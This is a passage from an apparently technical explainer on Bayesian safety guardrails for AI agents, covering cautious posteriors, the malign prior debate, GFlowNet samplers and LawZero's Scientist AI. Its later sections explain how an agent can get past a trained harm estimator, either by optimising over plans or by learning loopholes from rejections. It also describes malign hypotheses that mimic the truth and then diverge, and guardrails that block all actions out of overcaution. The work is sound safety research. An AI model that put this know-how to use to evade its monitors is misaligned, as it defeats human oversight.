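The true model can have zero prior weight even if the designer has ruled nothing out. Suppose a coin's bias could be any number between 0 and 1, and the prior is spread evenly over all of them. There are uncountably many such numbers, so each has zero weight. The lower bound on the true model's posterior weight is delta times its prior weight, so here the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

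In the coin example, the posterior still narrows around the true bias. But Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1986 that when a problem has infinitely many unknowns, the posterior can fail to converge on the truth however much data arrives, even if the prior does not rule that truth out. Bengio and colleagues describe working out which truths the posterior will converge on in such cases as "a delicate problem", and they limit their theorems to sets of models that can be listed in a sequence.

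A designer could round the coin's bias to the nearest hundredth, which gives 101 hypotheses with positive weight. If the true bias is 0.3537, none of them is exactly right, but the posterior will concentrate on 0.35, which is close enough for most purposes.

Bengio and colleagues note that something similar happens more generally when the truth is not among the models and the observations are independent draws from one source. The posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest relative entropy (KL divergence) to the truth, which are the ones that would take the most data to tell apart from it. This is reliable for a finite list of models, but an infinite list needs further conditions.

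Two models can also be equally close to the truth. In an example from the same paper, a coin is fair, but one hypothesis says it favours heads and the other says it favours tails by the same amount. If that bias is 90%, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. Over an endless run of flips, the gap between heads and tails swings back and forth without limit, so the agent forever alternates between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

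With an alpha of 0.0005, a lead of four heads is enough to remove the second hypothesis from the alpha set. If that hypothesis were true, the chance that it would ever leave the set would be at most 0.1%. Because neither hypothesis is true, both leave repeatedly. If only one of them predicts that an action is harmful, the guardrail will sometimes block the action and sometimes allow it, depending on whether heads or tails is ahead.

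### The closest model can be wrong about a rare harm

Relative entropy is computed over everything the agent observes, most of which is routine. Suppose that running the chemical plant with the valve open causes an accident on one step in 1,000, and that a pressure reading is high on half of all steps. The agent has two models, both wrong.

| | Chance of a high reading | Chance of an accident | Relative entropy per step |
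|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0204 nats |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.0059 nats |

Model B is much closer to the truth, although it underestimates the danger by a factor of 1,000. Over a typical 1,000 steps, the pressure readings favour B by about 730 million to 1. The agent can expect one accident in that time, which favours A by only 1,000 to 1. With the accident-free steps included, the combined evidence favours B by about two million to 1.

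If the two models start with equal weight and there is no accident, A drops out of the alpha set, with alpha at 0.0005, after about 350 steps on average. An accident in roughly the next 320 steps would bring A back for a while. After that, B's lead is usually too large for one accident to undo, and it keeps growing because accidents are too rare to offset the pressure readings that favor B. The guardrail then puts the risk at one in a million and lets the valve stay open, even though accidents keep happening.

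An agent that updated only on the accident record would favour A, but it would need about 1,300 steps on average to remove B from the set. The plant would probably have had an accident by then.

### A posterior that moves away from the best model

The rule that the posterior finds the closest model can fail even in an ordinary-looking problem. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted curves to simulated data. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was random noise around zero. On tails, x and y were both exactly zero.

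The best curve is therefore a flat line at zero. The models in one version were polynomials of up to degree 50, and each assumed that the noise is equally large everywhere. This is false because the points from tails have no noise. The flat line was still among the models, had a substantial prior weight, and was the closest to the truth in relative entropy. Yet as the sample grew, the posterior put most of its weight on increasingly complicated models, which predicted badly.

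The points from tails cause the failure, even though they lie exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen left them out, standard Bayesian inference did well. A blend of many wiggly curves can imitate noise that is small in one place and large elsewhere, which no single model in the class can do. Bayes' rule therefore gives more weight to the curves in the blend, even though they are further from the flat line.

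Their repair slows learning by raising each model's likelihood, the probability it assigned to the data, to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying by the prior weight. A power of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and a power of 0 gives no learning. Their method sets the power from the data, at about 0.4 in the polynomial example.

A cautious agent could adopt this repair and keep the floor on the truth's weight. If the truth is on the list, the inverse of its weight still doesn't rise on average with a power below 1, so the betting argument still holds. But evidence against a false alarm also counts for less, and with a power of 0.4 the agent needs two and a half times as much of it.

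Grünwald and van Ommen say that whether such failures occur with real data needs further study. But their example does show that a designer can't assume a good approximation somewhere on the list is enough. Cohen and colleagues hope that something like this assumption holds when they suggest, without proving it, that if the best approximation of the demonstrator rarely causes a bad event, the imitator plausibly won't either.

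### How a broad prior causes overcaution

A universal prior includes every program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. This is a good way to avoid leaving out the truth, but it makes overcaution far worse.

Suppose the shortest program for the true model takes 100 bits, so its prior weight is 2^(−100), and delta is 0.05. The harm bound then requires an alpha below 0.05 × 2^(−100), or about 2^(−104.3). Suppose also that a rival model copies the true model but predicts disaster from one action that nobody has tried. If the rival's program is k bits longer, it has 2^(−k) times the true model's weight, and the data cannot change this ratio until somebody tries the action. Until then, even if the true model ends up with nearly all the weight, the rival stays in the alpha set if k is at most about 104.

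The same calculation for other prior weights gives these figures:

| Prior weight of the truth | Alpha has to be below | Rivals that can stay in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−100) | 4 × 10^(−32) | Up to 104 extra bits |
| One in a million | 0.00000005 | Up to 24 extra bits |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | Up to 10 extra bits |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | Up to 4 extra bits |

A hundred and four bits is enough for 13 characters of ordinary text, so almost any action with a short name has a rival that rules it out. Trying the action safely does not do much to eliminate such rivals. Suppose it takes 40 bits to say that disaster follows a certain opening of the valve, and 50 more to specify which opening, with any number up to a trillion allowed. A rival that predicts disaster from the next opening would still be in the set after almost a trillion safe ones.

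The guardrail would also block waiting, if waiting counts as an action, because a short rival hypothesis can predict harm from anything the agent does at a given step. With a universal prior and an alpha small enough for the theorem to apply, the guardrail would block every action from the first step. The same effect appeared in the exploding bandit with only 1,024 hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and ask whether one can bound how much it hampers the agent.

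### Letting the mentor act first

The mentor-led starting period that Cohen and Hutter propose could reduce this overcaution. If the posterior at the end of that period becomes the new prior and gives the truth a weight of 0.9, an alpha just under 0.045 is enough. A rival that takes 4 extra bits has a sixteenth of the truth's weight, about 0.056, and stays in the set. One that takes 5 has about 0.028 and drops out. All the other models share a weight of 0.1, so at most two of them can be in the set with the truth, far fewer than the 10^31 possible vetoes without this period.

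But the truth's posterior probability may never reach 0.9, however long the mentor acts. The mentor's actions provide no evidence against rivals that differ from the truth only about actions the mentor never takes. The truth can reach 0.9 only if the combined prior weight of those rivals is at most a ninth of its own.

Nobody can observe the true model's weight, either. The designer can see that some model has a weight of 0.9, but not whether that model is the true one. According to the agent's own posterior, it has a 10% chance of being false, twice the 5% failure rate the designer meant to allow.

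In the chemical plant, the model in which the valve is harmless has a weight of 0.99, and the explosion model has a weight of 0.01. If the mentor always leaves the valve shut, these weights are the same at the end of the period. A designer who assumes the leading model is true would set alpha just under 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. This excludes the explosion model, so if that model is true, the guardrail lets the agent blow up the plant. To be safe in this case, the designer has to allow for a true model with a weight of only 0.01, which means going back to an alpha of 0.0005. Rivals with up to 10 extra bits can then block actions again.

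The remedy therefore works best when the mentor has already safely done most of what the agent will try to do. It is nearly sufficient for an agent that only repeats the mentor's routine. For new actions, the mentor's data cannot determine how much weight to give the far-fetched warnings, so the designer still has to decide.

### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Cohen and colleagues note that there are no clear criteria for choosing one. Switching between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed length to any program, because a program of that length can translate between them. Theorists therefore often treat the choice as a detail, but if the translator takes 50 bits, switching can change the ratio between two models' weights by a factor of 2^50 or more. Enough data will usually cancel this out, unless the models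 agree about everything the agent observes and disagree only about an untried action.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that any policy a computer can carry out, even one that does nothing, has a universal prior under which AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, expects a reward of 0 forever if it ever departs from that policy. As long as the agent expects more than some small reward from following the policy, it does so and never finds out that this prediction was wrong.

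Realisability holds in this example because the prior gives positive weight to every environment that a program can simulate. Assuming that the prior includes the true environment is therefore not enough to make an agent sensible. A mentor would help, because each time the mentor departed from the policy without harm, that would be evidence against the models that predicted ruin.

### The malign prior argument

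A rival hypothesis that copies the truth and adds a disaster should take more bits to describe than the truth alone, but Paul Christiano has argued that some dangerous hypotheses could take fewer. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a forum post that disputes his argument, traces it to his 2016 blog post. Much of the later debate calls the universal prior the Solomonoff prior, as in Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

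In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano presents the argument as a story. A very short program generates a universe with simple laws, where intelligent life develops. After a very long time, its inhabitants notice that their universe is what a short program would produce. They conclude that somebody elsewhere may be using such programs to make predictions, and that they could influence this person's decisions. So they spend a tiny part of their resources on controlling what their universe's program outputs. They make the output match the data the person has seen, and can then insert a false prediction when it matters.

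For the agent, this whole universe is another hypothesis that fits the data. The true hypothesis has to specify the real universe and then pick out one particular camera in it, which may take many bits. The inhabitants of the simple universe can put their message wherever a short program would find it most easily. They don't all have to be devoted to the project. If the probability that they attempt it is only 1%, this adds less than 7 bits to the hypothesis.

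The reply in the same discussion, apparently by Cohen, is that the inhabitants could not know which part of their universe the program outputs. If the program has 80 output instructions, each with three possible settings, there are 3^80 combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and nothing the inhabitants can observe would reduce it. However intelligent they are, they can only guess, and a sensible agent would not put much effort into acting on a guess so unlikely to be right.

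Christiano answers that they could write the same message in many places at once instead of picking one combination. The places could include very high-energy events, star-sized clumps of matter or the view of a quadrillion cameras. Most combinations output nonsense and would not matter. Christiano concedes that the honest hypothesis has some advantage, because the real camera exists early in history, in a world with less going on, but expects it to be small.

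The post that disputes the argument also objects that it only works if understanding a universal prior well enough to manipulate it takes much less computing power than using the prior. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, since most problems have several algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency.

The dispute is about which of two programs is shorter, and nobody can write down either one. Kosoy proposed changing the prior so that the answer matters less. The prior would weight a universe's laws by their simplicity, but it would not penalize the length of the rule connecting those laws to the agent's observations, up to a large number of bits, as long as the rule is easy to compute. The malign hypothesis would then gain nothing from a shorter connecting rule. Christiano found the approach worrying because an attacker could exploit any flaw left in the prior.

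### How many queries disagreement takes

Cohen argued in a 2021 forum post that the imitator can be safe even if its prior contains malign hypotheses. A malign hypothesis can do damage only by departing from the truth, and that disagreement triggers a query as long as the truth is in the alpha set. The guardrail has similar protection. A malign model that underestimates the harm from a dangerous action cannot lower the highest estimate in the set, though one that overestimates the harm from a safe action can cause the guardrail to block it.

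The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested that many malign hypotheses might get around this by matching the truth's predictions perfectly until the truth drops out of the set, then all diverging from it at once. Cohen replied that the inverse of the truth's weight does not rise on average, so waiting cannot be expected to push the truth out. Perfect matching leaves the ratio of the weights unchanged. If alpha is small enough at the start, the truth will almost certainly stay in the set.

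That leaves the cost in queries. In Christiano's example of a thousand equally weighted models that each err at a different step, the imitator needs about as many queries as there are models. In the same discussion, Kosoy sketched a rule for predicting a yes-or-no choice that needs far fewer. It assumes that every hypothesis is deterministic, that the true one has at least a known prior weight, and that all the malign ones together have at most a known weight:

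1. Discard every hypothesis whose prior weight is below the minimum for the true one.
2. Add up the prior weights of the remaining hypotheses that predict yes, and of those that predict no.
3. If they all agree, or if one side leads by more than the total malign weight, follow that side.
4. Otherwise, ask the human and discard the hypotheses that were wrong.

A lead this large would still be a lead without the malign hypotheses, so they cannot have decided the outcome. While a lot of weight remains, the two sides are nearly equal at each query, so each answer removes about half of it. Once the remaining weight is down to about the total malign weight, each answer removes at least one hypothesis. The number of queries is therefore roughly

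log(1 ÷ malign weight) + (malign weight ÷ true weight)

If the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.001 and the malign ones have a total weight of at most 0.01, this gives roughly 17 queries instead of about 1,000.

Any plausible model can make the imitator query the mentor, whereas Kosoy's rule saves queries by letting a large majority override the other models, even if one of them is true. Kosoy therefore has to assume that following the majority is safe once the malign hypotheses are gone. In the chemical plant, neither model is malign, but the harmless-valve model has 99% of the weight, so the rule would follow it even if the explosion model were true.

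Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the number of queries for a deterministic human, and expected the ratio in the formula to be squared for a human who sometimes acts at random. But Christiano thought there was a significant chance that the ratio is 2^100 or more, which would make the number of queries impractically large. If the models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the honest one were 100 bits longer than a malign one.

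Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter. A malign model has to compute the truth before determining when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be a shorter program by itself. Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A malign model might produce its model of the human in this way. This refutes Cohen's argument as a general rule, but it does not show that the honest model is longer.

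Cohen also pointed out that one query is enough to stop a single malign model, even if its weight is a billion times that of the true model. The number of queries becomes unmanageable only if many such models depart from the truth at different steps. Cohen saw no reason for them to err at different steps, since a model gains nothing by erring early and using up the human's patience.

Christiano doubted this. He argued that with two billion competent malign models and only one billion queries, some of the two billion best opportunities to err must have at most an even chance of triggering a query. A model that erred on one of those occasions would have a good chance of success. Cohen answered that the agent does not ration its queries, because every disagreement triggers one. He cares about the share of steps that need a query over the long run, not the total number of queries.

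Cohen's answer is right about the imitator as defined, which has unlimited queries, but a company that employs the demonstrator might run out of them. If the company raises alpha to reduce interruptions, the set may exclude the truth, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to avoid assuming that one of the agent's hypotheses is a complete and correct model of the world. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of these probability assignments, and it is correct if any of them correctly describes the real world. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected result over the set.

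For example, a hypothesis might state only that an accident happens on at most one step in 1,000 while the valve is shut, and make no claim about the pressure readings. The real plant may fit this description even if it is far too complicated for any model on the list. The hypothesis also cannot lose to model B the way model A did, by being wrong about the pressure.

The agent still needs a true hypothesis with positive weight, although a partial one is easier to supply than a complete one. The agent must also allow for every outcome that the hypothesis doesn't rule out. If the hypothesis doesn't specify what happens when the valve opens, its set includes worlds in which the plant explodes, so the agent will leave the valve shut unless someone supplies the knowledge that opening it is safe.

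Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest looking for harm bounds for the guardrail that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single model has to describe the whole world correctly. They leave this as an open problem. In the comments on Cohen's post, Christiano was fairly uncertain whether infra-Bayesianism would work. Kosoy was more hopeful, but could not yet specify the right prior for it and thought that doing so would be most of the work of building a generally intelligent machine.

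## Computing the posterior and finding the cautious theory

A good prior is of little use to an agent that can't calculate its posterior. Exact calculation was possible in the experiments with the guardrail and the imitator because their lists of models were short, at 1,024 and 531,441 entries. An agent in a richer environment would need a far longer list.

### What an exact calculation takes

Cohen and Hutter wrote out an algorithm that approximates their pessimistic agent to any chosen accuracy, even if the list of models is infinite. It finds the beta set as follows:

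1. Take the models in order of prior weight, starting with the heaviest.
2. Give each model a score, which is its prior weight times the probability it gave to everything observed so far.
3. Add the scores of the checked models to the total prior weight of the unchecked ones.
4. Stop when the highest-scoring models hold more than a share beta of this sum, and each of them scores at least as much as the prior weight of the next unchecked model.

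An unchecked model's score can't exceed its prior weight, so models further down the list can't change the result. But the scores shrink with every observation, while the prior weight of the unchecked models shrinks only as the algorithm checks more of them.

Suppose that the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and gave each of 100 observations a probability of 1/2. Its score is then about 8 × 10^(−33). Even if this model has nearly all the posterior weight, with a beta of 0.95 the algorithm must continue until the unchecked models have a combined prior weight below about 4 × 10^(−34). If prior weights fall with the square of a model's rank, the algorithm must check more than 10^33 models. A computer that checked a billion models per second would need over 10^16 years.

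The agent also has to plan, and its algorithm does this by going through every possible future up to the point where later rewards hardly matter. For a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, that point is 44 steps ahead. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are 8^44 such futures, or about 5 × 10^39. Cohen and Hutter accept that the agent is practical only with a very simple class of models, and hope that better shortcuts for Bayesian reasoning will help.

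### Weighing, ranking and searching

A guardrail that uses the strong harm bound has to weigh the models, rank them to find the alpha set, and search that set for the model that predicts the most harm.

A model's score can often be computed in one pass through the data. Its posterior weight is harder to compute because it is the score divided by the sum of all the models' scores. *PowerFlow* (2026) describes the same obstacle in language models, where the sum would cover every possible response. Samplers avoid computing the sum by drawing models at random in proportion to their scores. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), an older family of methods, does this by moving from one model to a similar one, which requires only the ratio of their scores.

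Random draws are good enough for estimating an average. In the earlier example, a model with a weight of 0.001 gave an action a 40% probability of harm and the others gave zero, so the average was 0.0004. An estimate from 1,000 draws will usually be within 0.001 of that. But 1,000 independent draws miss the model that predicts harm with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The guardrail then calculates a worst-case probability of harm of 0 instead of 0.4.

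With 3,000 draws, the chance of a miss falls to 5%. But if the guardrail makes fresh draws for each action, that chance recurs every time, and over 25 actions with such an alarming model, the chance of at least one miss is about 72%. The theorem's delta, by contrast, covers every action in the run at once.

The agent can easily rank the models once it has found them, provided that it can calculate their scores. If it has overlooked a heavy model, the running totals come out too low, which can only let extra models into the alpha set. Overlooking a member of the set is more dangerous. In the earlier example, the alpha set had 1,001 members, one with a weight of 0.5 and the others with 0.0005 each. After 2,000 draws, about 368 of the lighter models would still be missing, and finding them all would take about 15,000 draws on average.

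The search adds further computation because the agent has to repeat it for every proposed action, since the theory that predicts an explosion if the valve opens may predict nothing unusual if a pump stops.

### Training a network to draw theories

Bengio proposes amortised inference, which means training a neural network to draw theories from the posterior or to estimate probabilities under it. Training takes a lot of computation, but answering each later question takes little. The network may also generalise from the theories in its training to similar ones. A larger network or longer training can improve the approximation without any new observations.

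Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, are one way to do this. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its score.

Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, used one to draw causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The network starts with no arrows. At each step it either adds an arrow or stops. If G′ is the graph G with one more arrow, the training condition is

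score(G′) × back(G′ to G) × stop(G) = score(G) × add(G to G′) × stop(G′)

stop(G) is the network's probability of stopping at G, and add(G to G′) is its probability of adding the arrow that turns G into G′. The fixed number back(G′ to G) is the probability assigned to G being the graph just before G′. If G′ has three arrows, any of them could have been added last, so this number can be 1/3. The condition involves only two graphs' scores at a time, so there is no need to add up the scores of all the graphs.

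Suppose the graph has only two variables, the valve's position and the pressure. The graph with no arrow scores 2, and the two graphs with one arrow each score 3. They tie because passive observation can't show which variable affects the other. The network should draw the three graphs with probabilities 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8, so it stops immediately with probability 1/4 and adds each of the two possible arrows with probability 3/8. After adding an arrow it always stops, because a second arrow would make a loop. For either arrow, the left side of the condition is 3 × 1 × 1/4 = 0.75, and the right side is 2 × 3/8 × 1 = 0.75.

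The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. If the sides are equal at every step, the network samples exactly from the posterior. *Trajectory balance* (2022) notes that minimising this loss gives the right distribution if the training procedure can reach every possible step.

### Experiments on causal graphs

With five variables there are 29,281 possible graphs, few enough for Deleu and colleagues to calculate the exact posterior. They generated 100 data points from each of 20 random graphs, and the network's probabilities for individual arrows correlated strongly with the exact ones. With twenty variables there are about 10^72 graphs, too many for an exact comparison, but the network recovered the arrows of the true graph about as well as existing methods did. With 50 variables its results varied more, partly because it had not fitted the training condition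 closely enough.

Results on real data were weaker. From 853 measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells, the network produced graphs that needed an average of 22.9 arrow changes to match a reference graph with 17 arrows. A graph with no arrows would have needed only 17. Graphs from six other methods needed between 18.1 and 23.3. The reference graph may also be wrong.

Another test used 5,400 measurements, including some from experiments that disturbed the cells. Deleu and colleagues measured how often each method ranked a real arrow above a false one, where guessing would score 0.5. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700 and an MCMC method 0.665.

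A guardrail also needs varied samples. On the 853 measurements, one rival method produced only two distinct graphs in 1,000 draws, whereas the GFlowNet produced many. But the GFlowNet became harder to train as the dataset grew, because adding one arrow could change a graph's score enormously. This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to collect data for years.

A causal graph alone isn't enough to predict the probability of an accident, which also depends on how strong each effect is. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extended the method to sample the graph and the effect strengths together.

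### Experiments on language models

In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to models with up to 6 billion parameters. They first asked a model for random whole numbers up to 100. It strongly favoured some numbers, and the KL divergence between its outputs and a uniform distribution was 3.37. GFlowNet training reduced this to about 0.0001. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to give valid numbers but did not remove the bias, because every valid number earned the same reward.

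They then treated a chain of reasoning as a hidden explanation that connects a question to its answer. A chain's score is the probability the original model gives to the question, chain and answer together. They trained models on 1,000 addition and subtraction problems with three or four numbers, plus 50 worked solutions, and tested them on longer problems too.

| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
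|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reward-maximising reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The reward-maximising model found high-scoring chains that made no sense as arithmetic. Sampling in proportion to the score reduces this danger because the network doesn't settle on one flaw in the scoring. But Hu and colleagues point out that their method improves a model's inference and not its knowledge, so if the original model is wrong about what makes a plant explode, the new one will be too.

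### What has changed since 2025

Recent work has scaled up this kind of training and made it more reliable. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists uses from 2025 in mathematical reasoning and in generating varied attacks to test language models. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model that reached a rating of 2048 on the programming contest site Codeforces. These systems show that the training method scales, but they sample text in proportion to a reward rather than world models from a posterior.

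Samplers can still overlook probable regions. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows that a GFlowNet may sample too often from a region it has learned well and misrepresent others that are just as probable.

In October 2026, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, proved a limit on such errors:

divergence from the target ≤ c × √(2 × coverage factor × training loss)

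The divergence is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and c is at most 2 if the network trains on whole sequences of steps. The coverage factor is large if training rarely includes the sequences on which the network is wrong. They also proved that, with good coverage, the expected divergence shrinks with the square root of the training time, down to a floor set by what the network can represent.

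Suppose the posterior gives an alarming theory a weight of 0.001 and the trained network draws it once in a million times. This error raises the divergence by only about 0.007. With a coverage factor of 1,000, the theorem can't rule out such an error unless the training loss is below about 6 billionths. If training never includes the theory, the coverage factor is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

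Bengio considers missing theories the most serious kind of error. Giving an implausible theory too much weight can only add caution, and further training can correct slightly inaccurate weights. But a network hardly ever samples a theory it has missed, so sampling from it doesn't reveal the gap. Bengio therefore wants training to also use theories from a more exploratory generator and every theory in the scientific literature. The network might then miss only dangers that no human theory predicts, though people would also struggle to notice those.

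### Searching for the theory that predicts harm

The network could learn to draw theories on the assumption that the proposed action does harm. The chance of drawing a theory is then proportional to its weight times the probability of harm it predicts. In the worked case, only the model with a weight of 0.001 predicts harm, so the first draw finds it. If all the others gave a 1% probability of harm, this model would make up about 4% of the draws, and 77 draws would find it with a probability of 95%, compared with 3,000 draws for ordinary sampling.

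Bengio and colleagues also suggest sampling at a low temperature, which means raising each score to a power above 1 so that the sampler favors the highest scores more strongly. In the earlier example that misled the rule from Proposition 3.3, the product of weight and harm was 0.0005 for a theory that predicted almost no harm and 0.0004 for the alarming theory. If the score is this product, then at a temperature of 0.1, which raises it to the tenth power, the sampler picks the less alarming theory about 90% of the time, even though the strong bound depends on the alarming one. For that bound, the weight should decide only whether a theory is in the alpha set, and the score should be the predicted harm alone.

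Experiments from 2023 give some evidence that low-temperature training works. Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to find likely next sentences, and at low temperatures it found more likely ones than the best standard search method. The two were comparable when the standard method received five times the computation. But missing the most alarming theory can be fatal, which is far more serious than missing the most likely sentence.

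A search can miss a theory whose product of weight and harm exceeds the threshold, so Bengio and David Dalrymple are interested in using branch and bound to prove that no such theory exists. This method divides the theories into groups, calculates an upper limit on the product within each group, and subdivides any group whose limit is above the threshold. If every group's limit ends up below the threshold, no theory's product can exceed it, including theories the search never sampled. Calculating a useful limit for a whole group at once is hard if the theories are arbitrary computer programs.

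### Partial theories

A complete theory of a chemical plant would be enormous, and most of it would be irrelevant to the valve. Bengio and colleagues hope to use partial explanations instead, such as "the seal is worn and will fail under pressure", which are much easier to propose and check.

A partial theory doesn't give a probability to all the data, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply to it directly. Its weight is the total weight of the complete models in which it is true. Partial theories can help the search. If 500 complete models each have a weight of 0.0001 and all include a worn seal, each model is hard to find, but the partial theory that the seal is worn has a weight of 0.05.

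However, those models may assign different probabilities to harm. If one assigns 90% and the rest assign 10%, the partial theory predicts about 10%. If the first model is true, the guardrail underestimates the risk by a factor of nine, even though the partial theory is correct. A new theorem would have to limit this error.

In the LawZero paper of July 2026, Bengio and colleagues describe a design based on such statements. A network estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes a few relevant hidden statements, and the system averages over whether they are true. Suppose the network estimates a 5% probability that a seal is worn, a 40% probability of harm if it is, and a 0.1% probability of harm if it isn't. The overall probability of harm is then 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 2.1%.

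This is an average rather than a worst case, so the paper's guarantee applies to harm as the ideal posterior would predict it. The guarantee does not establish whether that posterior accounts for the relevant dangers.

### Describing harm in ordinary language

Bengio and colleagues would rather define harm in words than by labelling examples. They would give some weight to each reading of the words, as in the river pollution example. They think it impractical to label enough examples by hand, and Bengio adds that a network could easily overfit the labels. The definition could come from a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

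A system that learns from text must also separate what people write from what is true. The LawZero design records an operator's note that a gas leak was harmless as "the operator wrote that the leak was harmless". It treats "the leak was harmless" as a separate hidden statement with its own probability. This could help with the faulty gas alarm discussed earlier, because the system would no longer treat a log entry reporting no harm as an observation that nobody was hurt. It would still need other evidence to discover that the log was wrong.

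The LawZero paper specifies what this conversion of text must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. It also assumes that the network will learn to judge truth in areas where nearly all its data are claims by people. The paper says experiments would have to confirm this.

### Cheaper stand-ins

A simpler method is to train a small ensemble of models separately on the same data and act on the most pessimistic one. For example, a developer could train five reward models, which estimate how good an outcome is, and use the lowest estimate. This method doesn't require computing a posterior or searching for the cautious theory.

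Five independent draws from the posterior would miss a theory with a weight of 0.001 about 99.5% of the time. Separately trained networks share their data and usually their design, so they are not even independent draws, and they can all make the same mistake. The number of networks is also not connected to delta. Because a reward model scores outcomes without predicting them, a pessimistic score does not protect against harm when the agent is wrong about what its action will cause.

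An ensemble may still do well on average. In the test on 853 protein measurements, Deleu and colleagues included an ensemble of graphs, each learned from a resampled version of the data. It scored 0.548 for ranking arrows, and the GFlowNet scored 0.541.

| Stand-in | What it computes | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | One estimate of harm, averaged over theories | The upper bound on the true risk |
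| Worst case over posterior draws | The highest harm among the sampled theories | The bound, whenever the draws miss the decisive theory |
| Search guided by predicted harm | The most alarming theory it can find | The bound, unless someone proves that the search missed nothing |
| Partial theories | Harm averaged over all models that share a claim | The bound, if those models disagree about the danger |
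| Ensemble of reward models | The lowest of a few scores | Any link to the prior, the posterior or delta |

A guardrail can estimate harm with several of these methods and use the highest estimate. Adding a method never lowers that estimate, so the guardrail still blocks every action it would have blocked before, though it may raise more false alarms.

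## Whether a trained estimator of harm can be trusted

A trained network will be wrong about how harmful some actions are, and an agent searching through many actions may find the ones it is wrong about. If the guardrail used an exact posterior, searching through more actions wouldn't help the agent get past it.

### Errors from scarce data

A network trained on thousands of records about valves and only two about a new catalyst may be confidently wrong about the catalyst. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., LawZero, July 2026) compares such errors to the failure of an established scientific theory when it is first tested under new conditions.

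Overconfident answers provably become rare with enough training if the network converges to the exact posterior on nearly all the questions it will face. For example, an answer might count as overconfident if the network estimates the risk of an explosion at below 0.5% when the posterior probability is above 1%. But rarity is reassuring only if the questions are chosen independently of the network's weaknesses. If one question in 100,000 gets an overconfident answer, an agent that chooses its own proposals may raise that question every time.

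### Errors that the agent finds

Suppose the agent in the chemical plant considers 10,000 plans. In 1,000 of them, it takes a shortcut that increases production but has a 50% chance of causing an accident. The other 9,000 are safe. The network approves all the safe plans and rejects 99% of the dangerous ones, so about 10 dangerous plans get through.

An agent that picks one of the approved plans at random will pick a dangerous one about once in 900 times, and the chance of an accident is about 0.06%. With the same network, an agent that picks the most productive approved plan will pick a dangerous one whenever the network approves at least one. If the network's errors are independent, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%, and the chance of an accident is about 50%.

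This happens even if the agent deceives no one and only prefers high production, because the most productive approved plans are ones the network approved by mistake.

An agent can exploit a guardrail's errors even more effectively if it learns from the guardrail's decisions. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Bengio described an agent that sees which of its proposals the guardrail rejected and learns where the loopholes are, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. He called a fully adversarial contest between the two "hopeless" because no neural network is ever perfect.

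Bengio suggests that the network also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the guardrail can reject any action the network is unsure about. This helps, but the reliability estimate can be wrong too. If the network misses one dangerous plan in 100 and the reliability estimate catches nine in ten of those errors, one dangerous plan in 1,000 still gets through. An agent with 1,000 dangerous plans to choose from then has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets through.

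He also suggests training the agent and the guardrail together, as a single network that answers both kinds of question. The developers could then keep the agent from optimising hard where the harm estimates are uncertain. Joint training isn't possible when the guardrail monitors another company's agent, which is LawZero's first planned use. For that case, *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the network with other controls that are at least partly independent of it, so that a plan has to pass several checks with different weaknesses.

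### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The errors would be more dangerous if the network had goals of its own and underestimated harm whenever that served them. LawZero's design is meant to prevent this. It goes back to Bengio's 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it.

The Scientist AI Predictor takes a context and a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its training target is the exact Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates this posterior without regard to the effects of its answers, though an honest predictor can still be wrong.

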